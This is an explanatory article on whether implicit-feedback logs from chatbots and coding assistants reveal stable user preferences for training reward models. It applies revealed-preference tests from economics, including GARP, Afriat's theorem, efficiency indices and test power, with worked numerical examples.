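# Can logs of ordinary user behavior reveal stable preferences for training AI systems?

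## Behavior logs, preferences and three senses of stability

AI assistants, such as chatbots and coding tools, keep interaction logs that record what the user and the system did, including messages, clicks, edits and timing. Developers increasingly train models on these logs, on the theory that what people do with an answer shows what they wanted from it. Economists have worked with a similar theory since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a person's preferences from their choices. They have since built tests of whether a set of choices could have come from stable preferences. The same question arises for AI training, because a model trained on current behavior will later serve people on other tasks and interfaces.

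Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that sorts invoices by date. The assistant writes a draft. The programmer clicks "regenerate", pastes the second draft into the project, changes two lines and closes the window. The log records five actions by the programmer, but they may not all express a judgment of the assistant's work.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a sorting function, clicks "regenerate", keeps the second draft, edits it and closes the window. Most of these actions are weaker evidence of the programmer's preferences than they seem. The request shows that the programmer wants a sorting function, but probably not everything the function should do. The programmer may have clicked "regenerate" because the first draft was bad, or only because another look would take a few seconds. The click can't count as a comparison between the two drafts, because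 the programmer hadn't seen the second one yet. Keeping the second draft is much better evidence, because by then the programmer had seen both (and could still go back to the first, if the interface allowed it). The edit shows that the programmer preferred the changed version by enough to bother typing it. It shows little about the unchanged lines, which the programmer may have approved or never read. The programmer may have closed the window because the job was finished or because they gave up on it.

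### What an assistant can record

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers. Implicit feedback is behavior that someone else reads as a judgement, although the user did not mean it as one. Everything the programmer did above is implicit feedback.

Chatbots yield a wide range of both. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clicks, copies and skips. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they come back the next day. Users' messages also contain a good deal of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these messages with an existing scheme that has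 one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and supplies the correction, or asks for something the answer left out.

Coding tools add signals from the work itself. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company behind the code editor Cursor tracks whether its assistant's edits persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports both an acceptance rate for its Copilot tool and a count of "accepted and retained characters", presumably because people sometimes accept suggestions and then delete them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and, through webcams, eye movements while paid participants compared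 pairs of answers. In that experiment, the movements carried some information about preferences, but not much. With those features, a model predicted which answer a participant preferred about 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent from the text alone and 50 percent for guessing.

Papers use the two terms differently. Han and colleagues call Meta's "Love" reaction implicit, although the user has to press and hold a message and pick a heart, which is about as deliberate as a thumbs-up. Liu and colleagues count a typed "Great job!" as implicit because it comes up during the conversation. This case is borderline because the user means the comment as a judgement but addresses it to the assistant, not to anyone collecting ratings.

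Developers want implicit feedback mainly because explicit feedback is scarce. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites Lounamaa (2024) for the figure that 1 to 3 percent of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and adds that the people who do rate answers often hold extreme opinions. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 percent of all messages from Meta's assistant receive a Love reaction. By contrast, Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers can see which suggestions users accept (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Collecting this data doesn't interrupt users. The data also comes from real users, who are the hardest part of the working environment to simulate, as Jackson and colleagues note in their post on Composer.

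The frequency of implicit feedback depends on what one counts. The *DRIFT* paper uses a dataset of 88,920 real conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users' satisfaction. About 12 percent showed dissatisfaction, 5 percent showed satisfaction, and the rest showed neither. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations. But most of the 109 conversations they annotated came from a set where earlier annotators had already marked some feedback, so their share is probably too high.

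And when a user does nothing, what does that mean? The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues has a neat way to put the problem. Let Y* be 1 if the user likes an answer and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if the user is disposed to act on liking it, say by copying. The log contains only the product:

Y = Y* × T

A copy (Y = 1) therefore means that the user liked the answer, but the absence of a copy could mean either that the user disliked it or that they liked it and had no reason to copy it. T also varies with the task. Suppose users like 60 percent of answers both to factual questions and in casual chat, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only one in twenty of the chat answers they like. The copy rates would be 30 percent and 3 percent, and a developer who treated copying as a measure of liking would wrongly conclude that users liked the factual answers ten times as often.

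Sometimes the people who build a log simply define which behavior counts as a preference. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion plugin that reports a rejection whenever the user makes another edit or fails to press Tab within ten seconds. The plugin would therefore report a rejection if a programmer spent those ten seconds answering the phone.

### Preference, utility and choice

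The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "someone prefers X to Y". A thumbs-up on a single answer expresses that the answer was good but doesn't compare it with another, so it is not yet a preference. To infer a preference from an act, one needs the choice set, or menu, meaning the options the person could have taken at the time.

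A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning each option X a number u(X), so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options or call them equal) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 300, 2 and 1.

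In 1938, Samuelson proposed removing the psychology from preference by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference in terms of choice. In its simplest form, the rule is that X is at least as good as Y for a person who chose X from a menu that also contained Y. Economists then call X "revealed preferred" to Y. By this rule, the programmer's second draft is revealed preferred to the first if the first was still available. The rule can't be applied to closing the window until someone specifies what else the programmer could have done.

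According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists mostly still infer preference orderings from choices and use choices to test whether such orderings exist, but they tend to think of preferences as states of mind rather than mere patterns in behavior. One argument for this view, which is especially strong for AI assistants, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose the programmer kept the second draft, mistakenly believing that it handled time zones correctly. The programmer wanted a working function, but the log shows the choice of a broken one, and the choice alone doesn't reveal whether the programmer wanted that function as it was or was mistaken about it.

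### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score that estimates how much people want that answer. To train one in the standard way, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a record of which answer a person preferred. The model scores both answers, and a formula converts the two scores into a predicted probability of each choice. Training adjusts the model across the whole dataset so that it assigns higher probability to the recorded choices. After that, developers train the assistant itself to produce answers that score highly, often with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

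The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5. Training works in the other direction, estimating the difference in scores from people's choices. If 73 of 100 people pick A, the best-fitting difference is very close to 1.

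So unlike the utilities above, these scores have meaningful gaps between them. A gap measures how lopsided the choices were. If everybody picks A over B because A has one fewer typo, the fitted gap grows very large, even though nobody cares much. Strength of feeling affects the gap only to the extent that people choose more reliably when they feel strongly.

The formula also requires pairs, which most logged signals don't provide. Han and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry loss to train their helpfulness model on expert annotators' comparisons. For Love reactions, which aren't paired, they instead trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a single message would receive one.

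### What "stable" can mean

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer to a given prompt one score. It has no term for the date, the side of the screen on which the answer appeared, or the other answers on offer. A developer can include some of these factors in the prompt, but any left out must not distort the scores. The formula therefore requires stable preferences, and "stable" covers at least three properties that people often confuse.

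One sense of stability is consistency, meaning that a person's choices do not contradict one another. Someone who picks draft 1 over draft 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1 has made choices that no single ranking can produce. Each of these choices can still be sensible, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia about boxes of Christmas ornaments, adapted here to code. Suppose the drafts differ slightly in comments, naming and layout, and the programmer notices only the larger differences. The programmer then picks 1 over 2 for its better comments, 2 over 3 for its better names, and 3 over 1 for its better layout. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, is the standard formal test for contradictions of this kind in purchases.

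Another property is persistence, which means the person would choose the same way next month. Preferences change with habit, age, social influence and beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, even though they care about their teeth as much as before. A programmer who asks for heavily commented code in January and terse code in June may simply have learned the language. Their choices may be consistent within each month but contradict each other when the two months are pooled.

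The third sense is context-independence, which means that a choice doesn't depend on how the options are presented or what surrounds them. Chang and colleagues found that participants read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one and focused on different parts of the text depending on which side it was on. Attention isn't preference, but people can hardly choose an answer because of a sentence they skipped. Choices can also depend on which other options are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices contradict each other if we record the options as "apple" and "nothing", but not if we record the apple as "the last piece of fruit" in the first case and "one of two pieces" in the second.

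Erna's case shows why the three properties are hard to separate in practice. Whether her choices are consistent depends on how finely someone describes the options, and logs record them coarsely. If a log lacks the date or the layout, a change of taste or layout will look like inconsistency. Some psychologists would go further and say that people often construct an overall preference when asked for it, influenced by how they are asked. If so, a better description of the context would explain the choices without revealing any context-free preference behind them.

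None of this settles whether the person would endorse the choice on reflection. Philosophers who tie welfare to preference usually mean preferences that have survived some scrutiny. Richard Arneson speaks of "ideally considered preferences", those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. A user might pick the more flattering of two answers every time, for years, on any screen, and still say, after thinking it over, that blunt criticism would have been more useful. Those choices are consistent, persistent and independent of context, and a reward model could predict them very well. Erna's choices, by contrast, shift with the menu, but she would presumably stand by every one of them.

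Reflective endorsement is also different from a developer's approval. Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that drew praise in one of their two datasets were "jailbreaking" attempts to get a model to do harmful things it would normally refuse. Those users may well have wanted what they praised, and might still want it after careful thought. A developer has good reasons not to train on their praise even if their preferences are stable.

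## How a revealed-preference test works

Economists worked out their consistency tests for shopping, where prices and a budget settle what else a person could have bought. Suppose a shopper spends 10 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, each time on the same two goods. On Monday the goods cost 1 and 2 per unit, or (1, 2) for short, and the shopper buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, or (2, 4). On Tuesday the prices are (2, 1) and the shopper buys (4, 2). Economists call each combination of goods a bundle. Each bundle cost 10 on the day the shopper bought it and would have cost 8 on the other day:

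| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On both days, the shopper bought more of whichever good was more expensive. That looks odd, and a revealed-preference test shows exactly why.

### From purchases to comparisons

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the standard definitions. A bundle x bought at prices p costs p·x. It is directly revealed preferred to every bundle y that would have cost no more at those prices (p·y ≤ p·x), and strictly revealed preferred to y if y would have cost less (p·y < p·x).

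The strict version assumes that the shopper would always like a little more of something. On Monday the shopper could have bought (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 on another unit of the second good. They bought (2, 4) instead, so they must like (2, 4) better than (4, 2), rather than equally well. Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite. Without the assumption, no purchases could fail the test, because a shopper who liked all bundles equally might buy anything.

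If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, even if the shopper could not have afforded z when buying x.

The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) forbids contradictions between two purchases. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, then y must not be strictly revealed preferred to x. The Monday and Tuesday purchases violate this rule. The generalized axiom (GARP) extends the rule to chains of comparisons of any length. If a chain leads from x to y, the shopper must not have bought y when x cost less.

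The Strong Axiom, or SARP, also covers chains but doesn't allow ties. Suppose both goods cost 1, and the shopper buys (4, 6) one day and (6, 4) the next. Both bundles cost 10 on both days, so the shopper could have bought either one each time, and the choices violate SARP. They satisfy GARP because neither bundle was ever strictly cheaper, and the shopper may like them equally. GARP is the right test unless the theory says every budget has a single best bundle, in which case SARP is.

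With only two goods, checking pairs is enough, since WARP and GARP are then equivalent. With three goods it isn't. Here is a shopper who makes three trips and spends 4 on each:

| | Cost of (1, 0, 1) | Cost of (1, 1, 0) | Cost of (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A, prices (1, 2, 3) | 4 (bought) | 3 | 5 |
| Trip B, prices (3, 1, 2) | 5 | 4 (bought) | 3 |
| Trip C, prices (2, 3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 (bought) |

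No two of these trips contradict each other, but A's bundle is preferred to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, so no ranking fits all three. GARP detects this cycle, but WARP doesn't because it only compares two trips at a time.

### Running the test

A computer can run the test on a graph. PrefGraph's *Axiomatic Consistency Tests*, the documentation for a software package, describes one in which each shopping trip is a point and each comparison is an arrow. To draw the arrows, the program computes, for every pair of trips i and j,

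a(i, j) = p_i·x_j − p_i·x_i

which is how much more j's bundle would have cost than i's on trip i. If the result is zero or negative, the program draws an arrow from i to j, and if it is negative, it marks the arrow as strict. For Monday and Tuesday both numbers are −2, so there are two strict arrows, one each way.

Next, the program finds the indirect comparisons, a step called taking the transitive closure. Warshall's algorithm takes each trip k in turn and, wherever arrows lead from i to k and from k to j, adds an arrow from i to j. In the three-trip example, the arrows from A to B and from B to C produce one from A to C. Finally, the program looks for a pair of trips in which i leads to j, directly or through a chain, and a strict arrow based directly on a purchase leads from j back to i. Trips A and C are such a pair, so the purchases violate GARP.

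Krishnamurthy (2025) states in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of trips. A thousand trips would require about a billion very simple operations, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

### Why passing means that a utility function exists

A shopper who maximizes a utility function will satisfy GARP, as long as more goods always mean more utility. Each arrow then means "at least as much utility" and a strict arrow means "more utility", so a forbidden cycle would require a bundle to have more utility than itself.

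The surprising part is the converse, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Afriat's theorem says that, for any finite set of purchases, these three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each per trip, such that for every pair of trips s and t, u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).
3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases, meaning that each bundle bought has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded.

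(Concave means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the corresponding average of their utilities.)

In the inequalities, u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λ_t is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to the shopper on that trip. A bundle that was 2 cheaper on trip t must therefore be worse by at least 2λ_t, and a bundle that was 4 dearer can be better by at most 4λ_t. For Monday and Tuesday, the inequalities are

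u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − 2λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − 2λ_Tue.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

If the shopper had bought (6, 2) on Monday instead, the choices would satisfy GARP. That bundle also costs 10 at Monday's prices, but it would have cost 14 on Tuesday. Monday's bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's is not revealed preferred to Monday's. To find the numbers, the proof by Dziewulski and colleagues starts with the bundles that rank below no others and works downwards. Here, we start with u_Mon = 0 and λ_Mon = 1. Tuesday's bundle was 2 cheaper on Monday, so we set u_Tue = −2. The remaining inequality is 0 ≤ −2 + 4λ_Tue, and λ_Tue = 1 satisfies it.

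These numbers yield a utility function for any bundle (a, b):

U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 12.

On Monday the shopper could afford any bundle with a + 2b ≤ 10, so no affordable bundle had a utility above 0, and (6, 2) has exactly 0. On Tuesday the limit was 2a + b ≤ 10, so no affordable bundle had a utility above −2, and (4, 2) has exactly −2. In the general construction, U is likewise the smallest of a set of expressions, one for each trip. Each expression sets an upper limit on the utility of the bundles the shopper could afford on that trip, and the Afriat inequalities guarantee that the bundle the shopper bought reaches that limit.

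Many other utility functions would also fit the data. For example, setting λ_Tue to 5 would give one that ranks some other bundles differently. Krishnamurthy points out that a concave, continuous function can rationalize any finite data that pass the test, so such data can't reveal whether the shopper's real utility function is concave and continuous. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that behavior can satisfy every axiom even when the goal behind it is terrible.

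A shopper with consistent preferences can also violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. Suppose a shopper with a budget of 3 buys one apple when an apple costs 3 and a pear 2, and one pear when the prices are reversed. Dziewulski and colleagues show that this is a violation, even though someone who cares only about the total number of pieces of fruit might do it, because the money saved by taking the cheaper fruit won't buy another piece. The problem disappears if the shopper could have spent the leftover money on something divisible. Whole units don't explain the Monday and Tuesday purchases, since the 2 left over on each day was enough for another unit.

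### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP gives only a yes or a no. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, prove that the answer depends only on the signs of the numbers a(i, j), so a contradiction worth a cent counts as much as one worth half the budget. Economists therefore use several indices to measure how far purchases are from passing. Here are four of them for the two examples that fail:

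| Index | Monday and Tuesday | Trips A, B and C | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.75 | Share of each budget that can stay in the comparisons without a contradiction |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.50 | 0.67 | Largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other |
| Money pump | 0.20 | 0.25 | Share of spending that a trader could extract |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.08 | Cheapest set of comparisons to discard, as a share of spending |

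Full consistency is a score of 1 on the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index and 0 on the other two. The shopper with two trips is more consistent by the CCEI and the money pump, while the shopper with three is more consistent by the other two indices.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far every budget must shrink, by the same factor e, before the contradictions disappear. If e = 0.8, each budget of 10 shrinks to 8. The alternative bundle costs exactly 8, so it is no longer strictly cheaper than the budget, and the contradiction disappears. At any larger e the contradiction remains, so the CCEI is 0.8. Software finds this threshold by trying a value of e, running the GARP test, and halving the remaining range each time.

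Many empirical papers say that a consumer with an efficiency index of 0.8 "wastes" 20 percent of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal the consumer could have reached for less money, and no utility function fits this consumer's choices. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a more careful reading, which Echenique accepts. In their reading, the 20 percent applies to the consumer's worst shopping trip, not to total spending. For every well-behaved utility function, there is at least one trip on which the consumer could have reached the same utility for about 20 percent less, and for some such function, the possible saving is not materially more than that on any trip.

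The index also depends on the weaker side of a contradiction, the choice where switching bundles would have saved less. In an example from Echenique, a consumer spends 1 on each of two trips. Buying the other trip's bundle instead would have cost 0.5 on one trip and 0.8 on the other. Shrinking the budgets to 0.8 removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 0.8, but swapping the bundles between trips would have cut total spending by 35 percent.

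Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the shopper buys (2, 4) on Monday, as in the original example, but (4, 3) on Tuesday. On Monday (4, 3) would have cost exactly 10, and on Tuesday (2, 4) was strictly cheaper, so the two choices violate GARP. Shrinking Monday's budget by any amount removes the violation, so the CCEI is still 1.

The Houtman–Maks index counts purchases instead of money. The shopper must drop one of two purchases to become consistent, which gives 1/2. Computing this index is much harder than checking GARP, because the program has to search through possible subsets of the purchases. He and Hu describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their new method still solved all their test cases with 1,000 slightly noisy purchases, within three minutes on average.

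The Houtman–Maks index can be more informative than the CCEI about whether preferences are stable. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have the same two sets of tastes. Over ten periods, Alice follows one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. But Alice's choices become consistent if we drop one of her ten purchases, which gives her a Houtman–Maks index of 0.9, while we have to drop half of Bob's.

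In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum imagine a trader who exploits the contradiction. The trader buys (2, 4) at Tuesday's prices for 8 and sells it to the shopper at Monday's prices for 10, then buys (4, 2) at Monday's prices for 8 and sells it to the shopper at Tuesday's prices for 10. The trader's profit is 4, or 0.2 of the shopper's total spending of 20.

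Real data usually contain many cycles, so researchers have to combine them. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that computing the mean or median money pump over all cycles is impractical for large datasets. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, average only over cycles of two purchases. This is practical, but it would miss the cycle formed by trips A, B and C.

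The minimum cost index is the smallest total value of comparisons that must be discarded to remove every cycle, divided by total spending. Monday's and Tuesday's comparisons are each worth 2, the difference between what the shopper spent and what the other bundle would have cost that day. Discarding either one breaks the cycle, so the index is 2/20, or 0.1. Dean and Martin introduced the index in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (2016) and designed it to respond to both the number and the severity of violations.

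### Menus without prices

Many choices, such as those between drafts, involve no prices, which makes the test simpler. An analyst draws an arrow from each chosen option to every other option on the same menu, then looks for a cycle. Picking draft 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, as in the earlier example, produces a cycle.

But without prices, no option is strictly cheaper than another, so a single choice can't show whether the person preferred the option they chose or was indifferent. Someone who likes all three drafts equally could make these choices without contradicting themselves. To treat the cycle as a violation, the analyst needs a reason to rule out indifference.

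One solution is to record every option the person would accept from each menu. Marcel Richter's 1966 congruence axiom uses such data. An accepted option counts as strictly better than a rejected one on the same menu, and the axiom rules out any cycle of comparisons that includes a strict one. Richter proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some complete and transitive preference accounts for them.

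Another solution is to assume that some options are plainly better than others, as more money is better than less. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a version of GARP for this case. If a person chooses x over z, and z is plainly better than y, then x is strictly revealed preferred to y, even if y wasn't on the menu.

The Houtman–Maks index can also be computed for choices from menus, and it is 2/3 for the three drafts if we rule out ties. The CCEI and the other money-based indices need prices or some substitute for them.

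### What a pass is worth

Some sets of budgets can't produce a violation. Suppose prices stay at (1, 2), and the shopper spends 10 one week and 20 the next. The shopper could have afforded the first week's purchase in the second week, but not the second week's purchase in the first. Every arrow therefore runs from the larger budget to the smaller one, so there can be no cycle. The same is true whenever the budget lines never cross, so even a shopper who chose at random would pass with a CCEI of 1.

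This is why a test's power matters. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring power as the chance that the test finds a violation when someone picks a point on each budget line uniformly at random. The Monday and Tuesday budget lines cross where the shopper buys 10/3 units of each good. A random Monday bundle costs less than the Tuesday bundle at Tuesday's prices if it contains less than 10/3 units of the first good. That quantity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so this happens a third of the time. By the same reasoning, a random Tuesday bundle costs less than the Monday bundle at Monday's prices a third of the time. A violation requires both, so the power is 1/9, and a random shopper would pass eight times out of nine. With five trips at each set of prices instead of one, the power rises to about 75 percent.

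With menus, the test's power similarly depends on which options are offered together. If a person chooses at random from each of the three possible pairs of three options, two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles, so the power is 25 percent. With all ten pairs of five options, the power is 88 percent. If no option appears on more than one menu, the power is zero.

The indices need a similar benchmark. In He and Hu's simulations with two goods, shoppers who chose at random had an average Houtman–Maks index of 0.52 over 200 purchases and 0.38 over 1,000. A score of 0.5 is therefore slightly below the random average for 200 purchases but above it for 1,000.

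Random choice is a crude benchmark, however, because few people shop at random, and a test that detects random choice may miss someone whose tastes drift a little. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, quote the complaint that there are many alternatives to rational choice "and no obvious benchmark". They describe two proposals by James Andreoni and colleagues. One draws the random choices from what people in the data bought. The other, for data that pass, measures how much the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared. In the consistent example above, with (6, 2) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday, the budgets would have to grow by 40 percent, which suggests that the test is weak.

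Gauthier and colleagues also ask how many purchases are needed to detect a departure from consistency of a given size. They compare a shopper who passes on ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. Their answer assumes that prices vary at random and that purchases don't jump when prices change slightly. With enough observations, any rule that fits the data must be close, on average, to the rule the shopper actually follows. If that rule is far from every consistent rule, no consistent rule will fit the data, and the shopper will probably fail the test. A pass therefore rules out large departures from consistency, but not arbitrarily small ones.

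The number of observations needed depends on how sharply purchases can respond to prices. Researchers rarely know this, so the authors present their result mainly as showing what is possible in principle. They also simulated shoppers who bought four goods and departed from consistency by varying amounts, then looked for the smallest sample of purchases that detected 90 percent of them. Their fitted curve implies that detecting the smallest simulated departures took about three times as many purchases as detecting the largest. Prices varied more in the simulations than they usually do in real data, which made violations easier to detect.

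## Turning an assistant's logs into choices that can be tested

Grocery records come close to the form that a consistency test needs, but the analyst still has to fill some gaps. PrefGraph's *Tutorial 1* tests two years of purchases by 2,222 households, using monthly prices for ten kinds of food and the quantities each household bought. A household's receipts don't show the price of food it didn't buy, so the tutorial uses the median market price. It also treats all milk products as one good, and adds up purchases by month because a single week contains too many zero quantities.

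An assistant's log leaves out more. It records what the user did but often not what else they could have done, and almost nothing in it has a price.

### What each signal compares

| Signal | What the user chose | Alternatives | Alternatives in the log? | Nearest thing to a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between two drafts | One draft | The other draft, a tie, not voting | Yes | Reading time |
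| Regeneration | A new draft, unseen | Keeping or editing the current draft | Only the current draft | A short wait, or part of a quota |
| Accepted or rejected edit | The suggestion, or doing without it | Typing the code, or leaving it alone | Sometimes, after a rejection | Keystrokes |
| Rephrasing | Another attempt | Settling for the answer, giving up, doing the work by hand | Only the answer | Typing and waiting |
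| Copying | Taking the text | Only reading it, retyping it, using an earlier answer | Only earlier answers | Almost nothing |
| Leaving | Whatever the user did next | Sending another message | No, and the log also lacks what the user did next | The user's time |

Votes are the cleanest signal. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and can vote on them. Each record holds the prompt, both answers, the models' names and the vote, so it shows all the options the voter had. Voters can also choose a tie, which helps to separate preference from indifference. However, they don't have to use the answer they vote for, unlike a programmer who pastes a draft into a project.

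Someone who clicks "regenerate" hasn't seen the next draft, so even a second click doesn't show whether they prefer draft 1 or draft 2. But regeneration is useful because the same draft can appear on several menus. If someone copies draft 1 when drafts 1 and 2 are available, regenerates, and then copies draft 2 from a menu of three, those choices contradict each other. Such contradictions are probably rare, and the user may have run draft 1 between the two choices and found a bug.

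A user who rephrases a request is choosing between continuing and stopping, not between the first answer and the second. The log also contains only the message, so a person or a model has to judge whether it is a rephrasing. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two authors sorted the same messages into six categories, and their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini put only 49 percent of messages in the right category when it had to label whole conversations.

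Accepting or rejecting a suggestion looks more like a choice between two options, but one of them is usually missing from the log. A programmer who accepts a suggestion has preferred it to typing the code, or to having no code there, but the log can't show what they would have typed. After a rejection, it may show what they typed instead, although the suggestion could have influenced that. Jackson and colleagues describe a simple version of the reward for Cursor's autocomplete that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, whatever the programmer would have written.

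We could treat "typing it myself" as an option on every menu, so that every accepted suggestion ranks above typing and every rejected one ranks below it. But we can't test this ranking if no suggestion appears twice, because we can explain any sequence of decisions by assigning a utility of 1 to each accepted suggestion, 0 to typing and −1 to each rejected suggestion.

The ranking would also be wrong, because typing isn't the same option each time. Suppose a programmer accepts a closing bracket, which saves one keystroke, and rejects a 40-line parser that was nearly right. If typing were a fixed option, these choices would imply that the programmer prefers the bracket to the parser. They show only that the programmer preferred accepting the bracket to typing it, and preferred whatever they had planned to do about parsing to accepting the parser.

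### Why new answers make the test empty

The same problem affects complete menus. Suppose an assistant generates every answer afresh, so that each answer appears on only one menu. When the user chooses, we draw arrows from the chosen answer to the others on that menu. No arrow leads onward from a rejected answer, because it never appears on another menu where the user could choose it. Every chain therefore ends after one step, and there can be no cycle.

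A utility function that assigns 1 to every chosen answer and 0 to every rejected answer explains all the choices, however the user made them. Someone who flipped a coin would pass the test, as would someone whose tastes changed completely every afternoon. The test therefore has zero power, no matter how many choices the log contains.

A cycle is possible only if each option in it wins on one menu and loses on another. Real votes almost never meet this condition. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) grouped Arena votes by prompt and pair of models, using only pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Over 99.9 percent of the groups contained a single vote, and the largest contained two.

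If each pair comes up only once, a cycle of pairwise votes requires at least three answers to the same prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, points out that three may not be enough. If a user picks answer 2 over both answer 1 and answer 3, no cycle can form, whatever they choose between 1 and 3. The same is true if answer 2 loses both comparisons. With random votes, answer 2 wins both or loses both half the time.

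The votes also have to come from the same person. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026), Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 each. So the average user cast too few votes to complete one triangle, even if all of them were about the same three answers.

### Grouping answers by attributes

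A reward model also has to score answers it has never seen, which it does by learning from features that answers share, such as length or tone. A tester can similarly treat all short answers as one option and all long answers as another. The same options then appear on many menus, so choices can contradict each other.

Some of those contradictions will be false. Suppose a user wants short answers when debugging and long ones when studying. They choose a short answer over a long one while debugging on Monday, then choose the long one while studying on Tuesday. If we pool the two days and rule out indifference, these choices contradict each other. Recording the task removes the contradiction, because there are then four options instead of two ("short, for debugging" and so on).

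But Monday's and Tuesday's menus no longer have any options in common, so this user would have passed the test whatever they chose. We can't tell from the log whether they have a sensible rule about length or picked at random on both days.

How much power does context cost? Suppose a user makes n choices between a short and a long answer, and we sort them into k contexts, with at least one choice in each. The user passes if they always choose the same length within a context. Someone choosing at random has 2^n equally likely patterns of choices, and 2^k of them pass, since there are two ways to pass in each context. The power is therefore

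1 − 2^(k − n)

With eight choices, this gives:

| Number of contexts | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 0% |

Treating debugging and studying as separate contexts barely reduces the test's power here. Power falls sharply only when there are nearly as many contexts as choices. But contexts multiply quickly, since two tasks, five programming languages and two levels of urgency make 20. For a user with three votes, slightly more than the Arena average, power is 75 percent with one context, 50 percent with two and zero with three.

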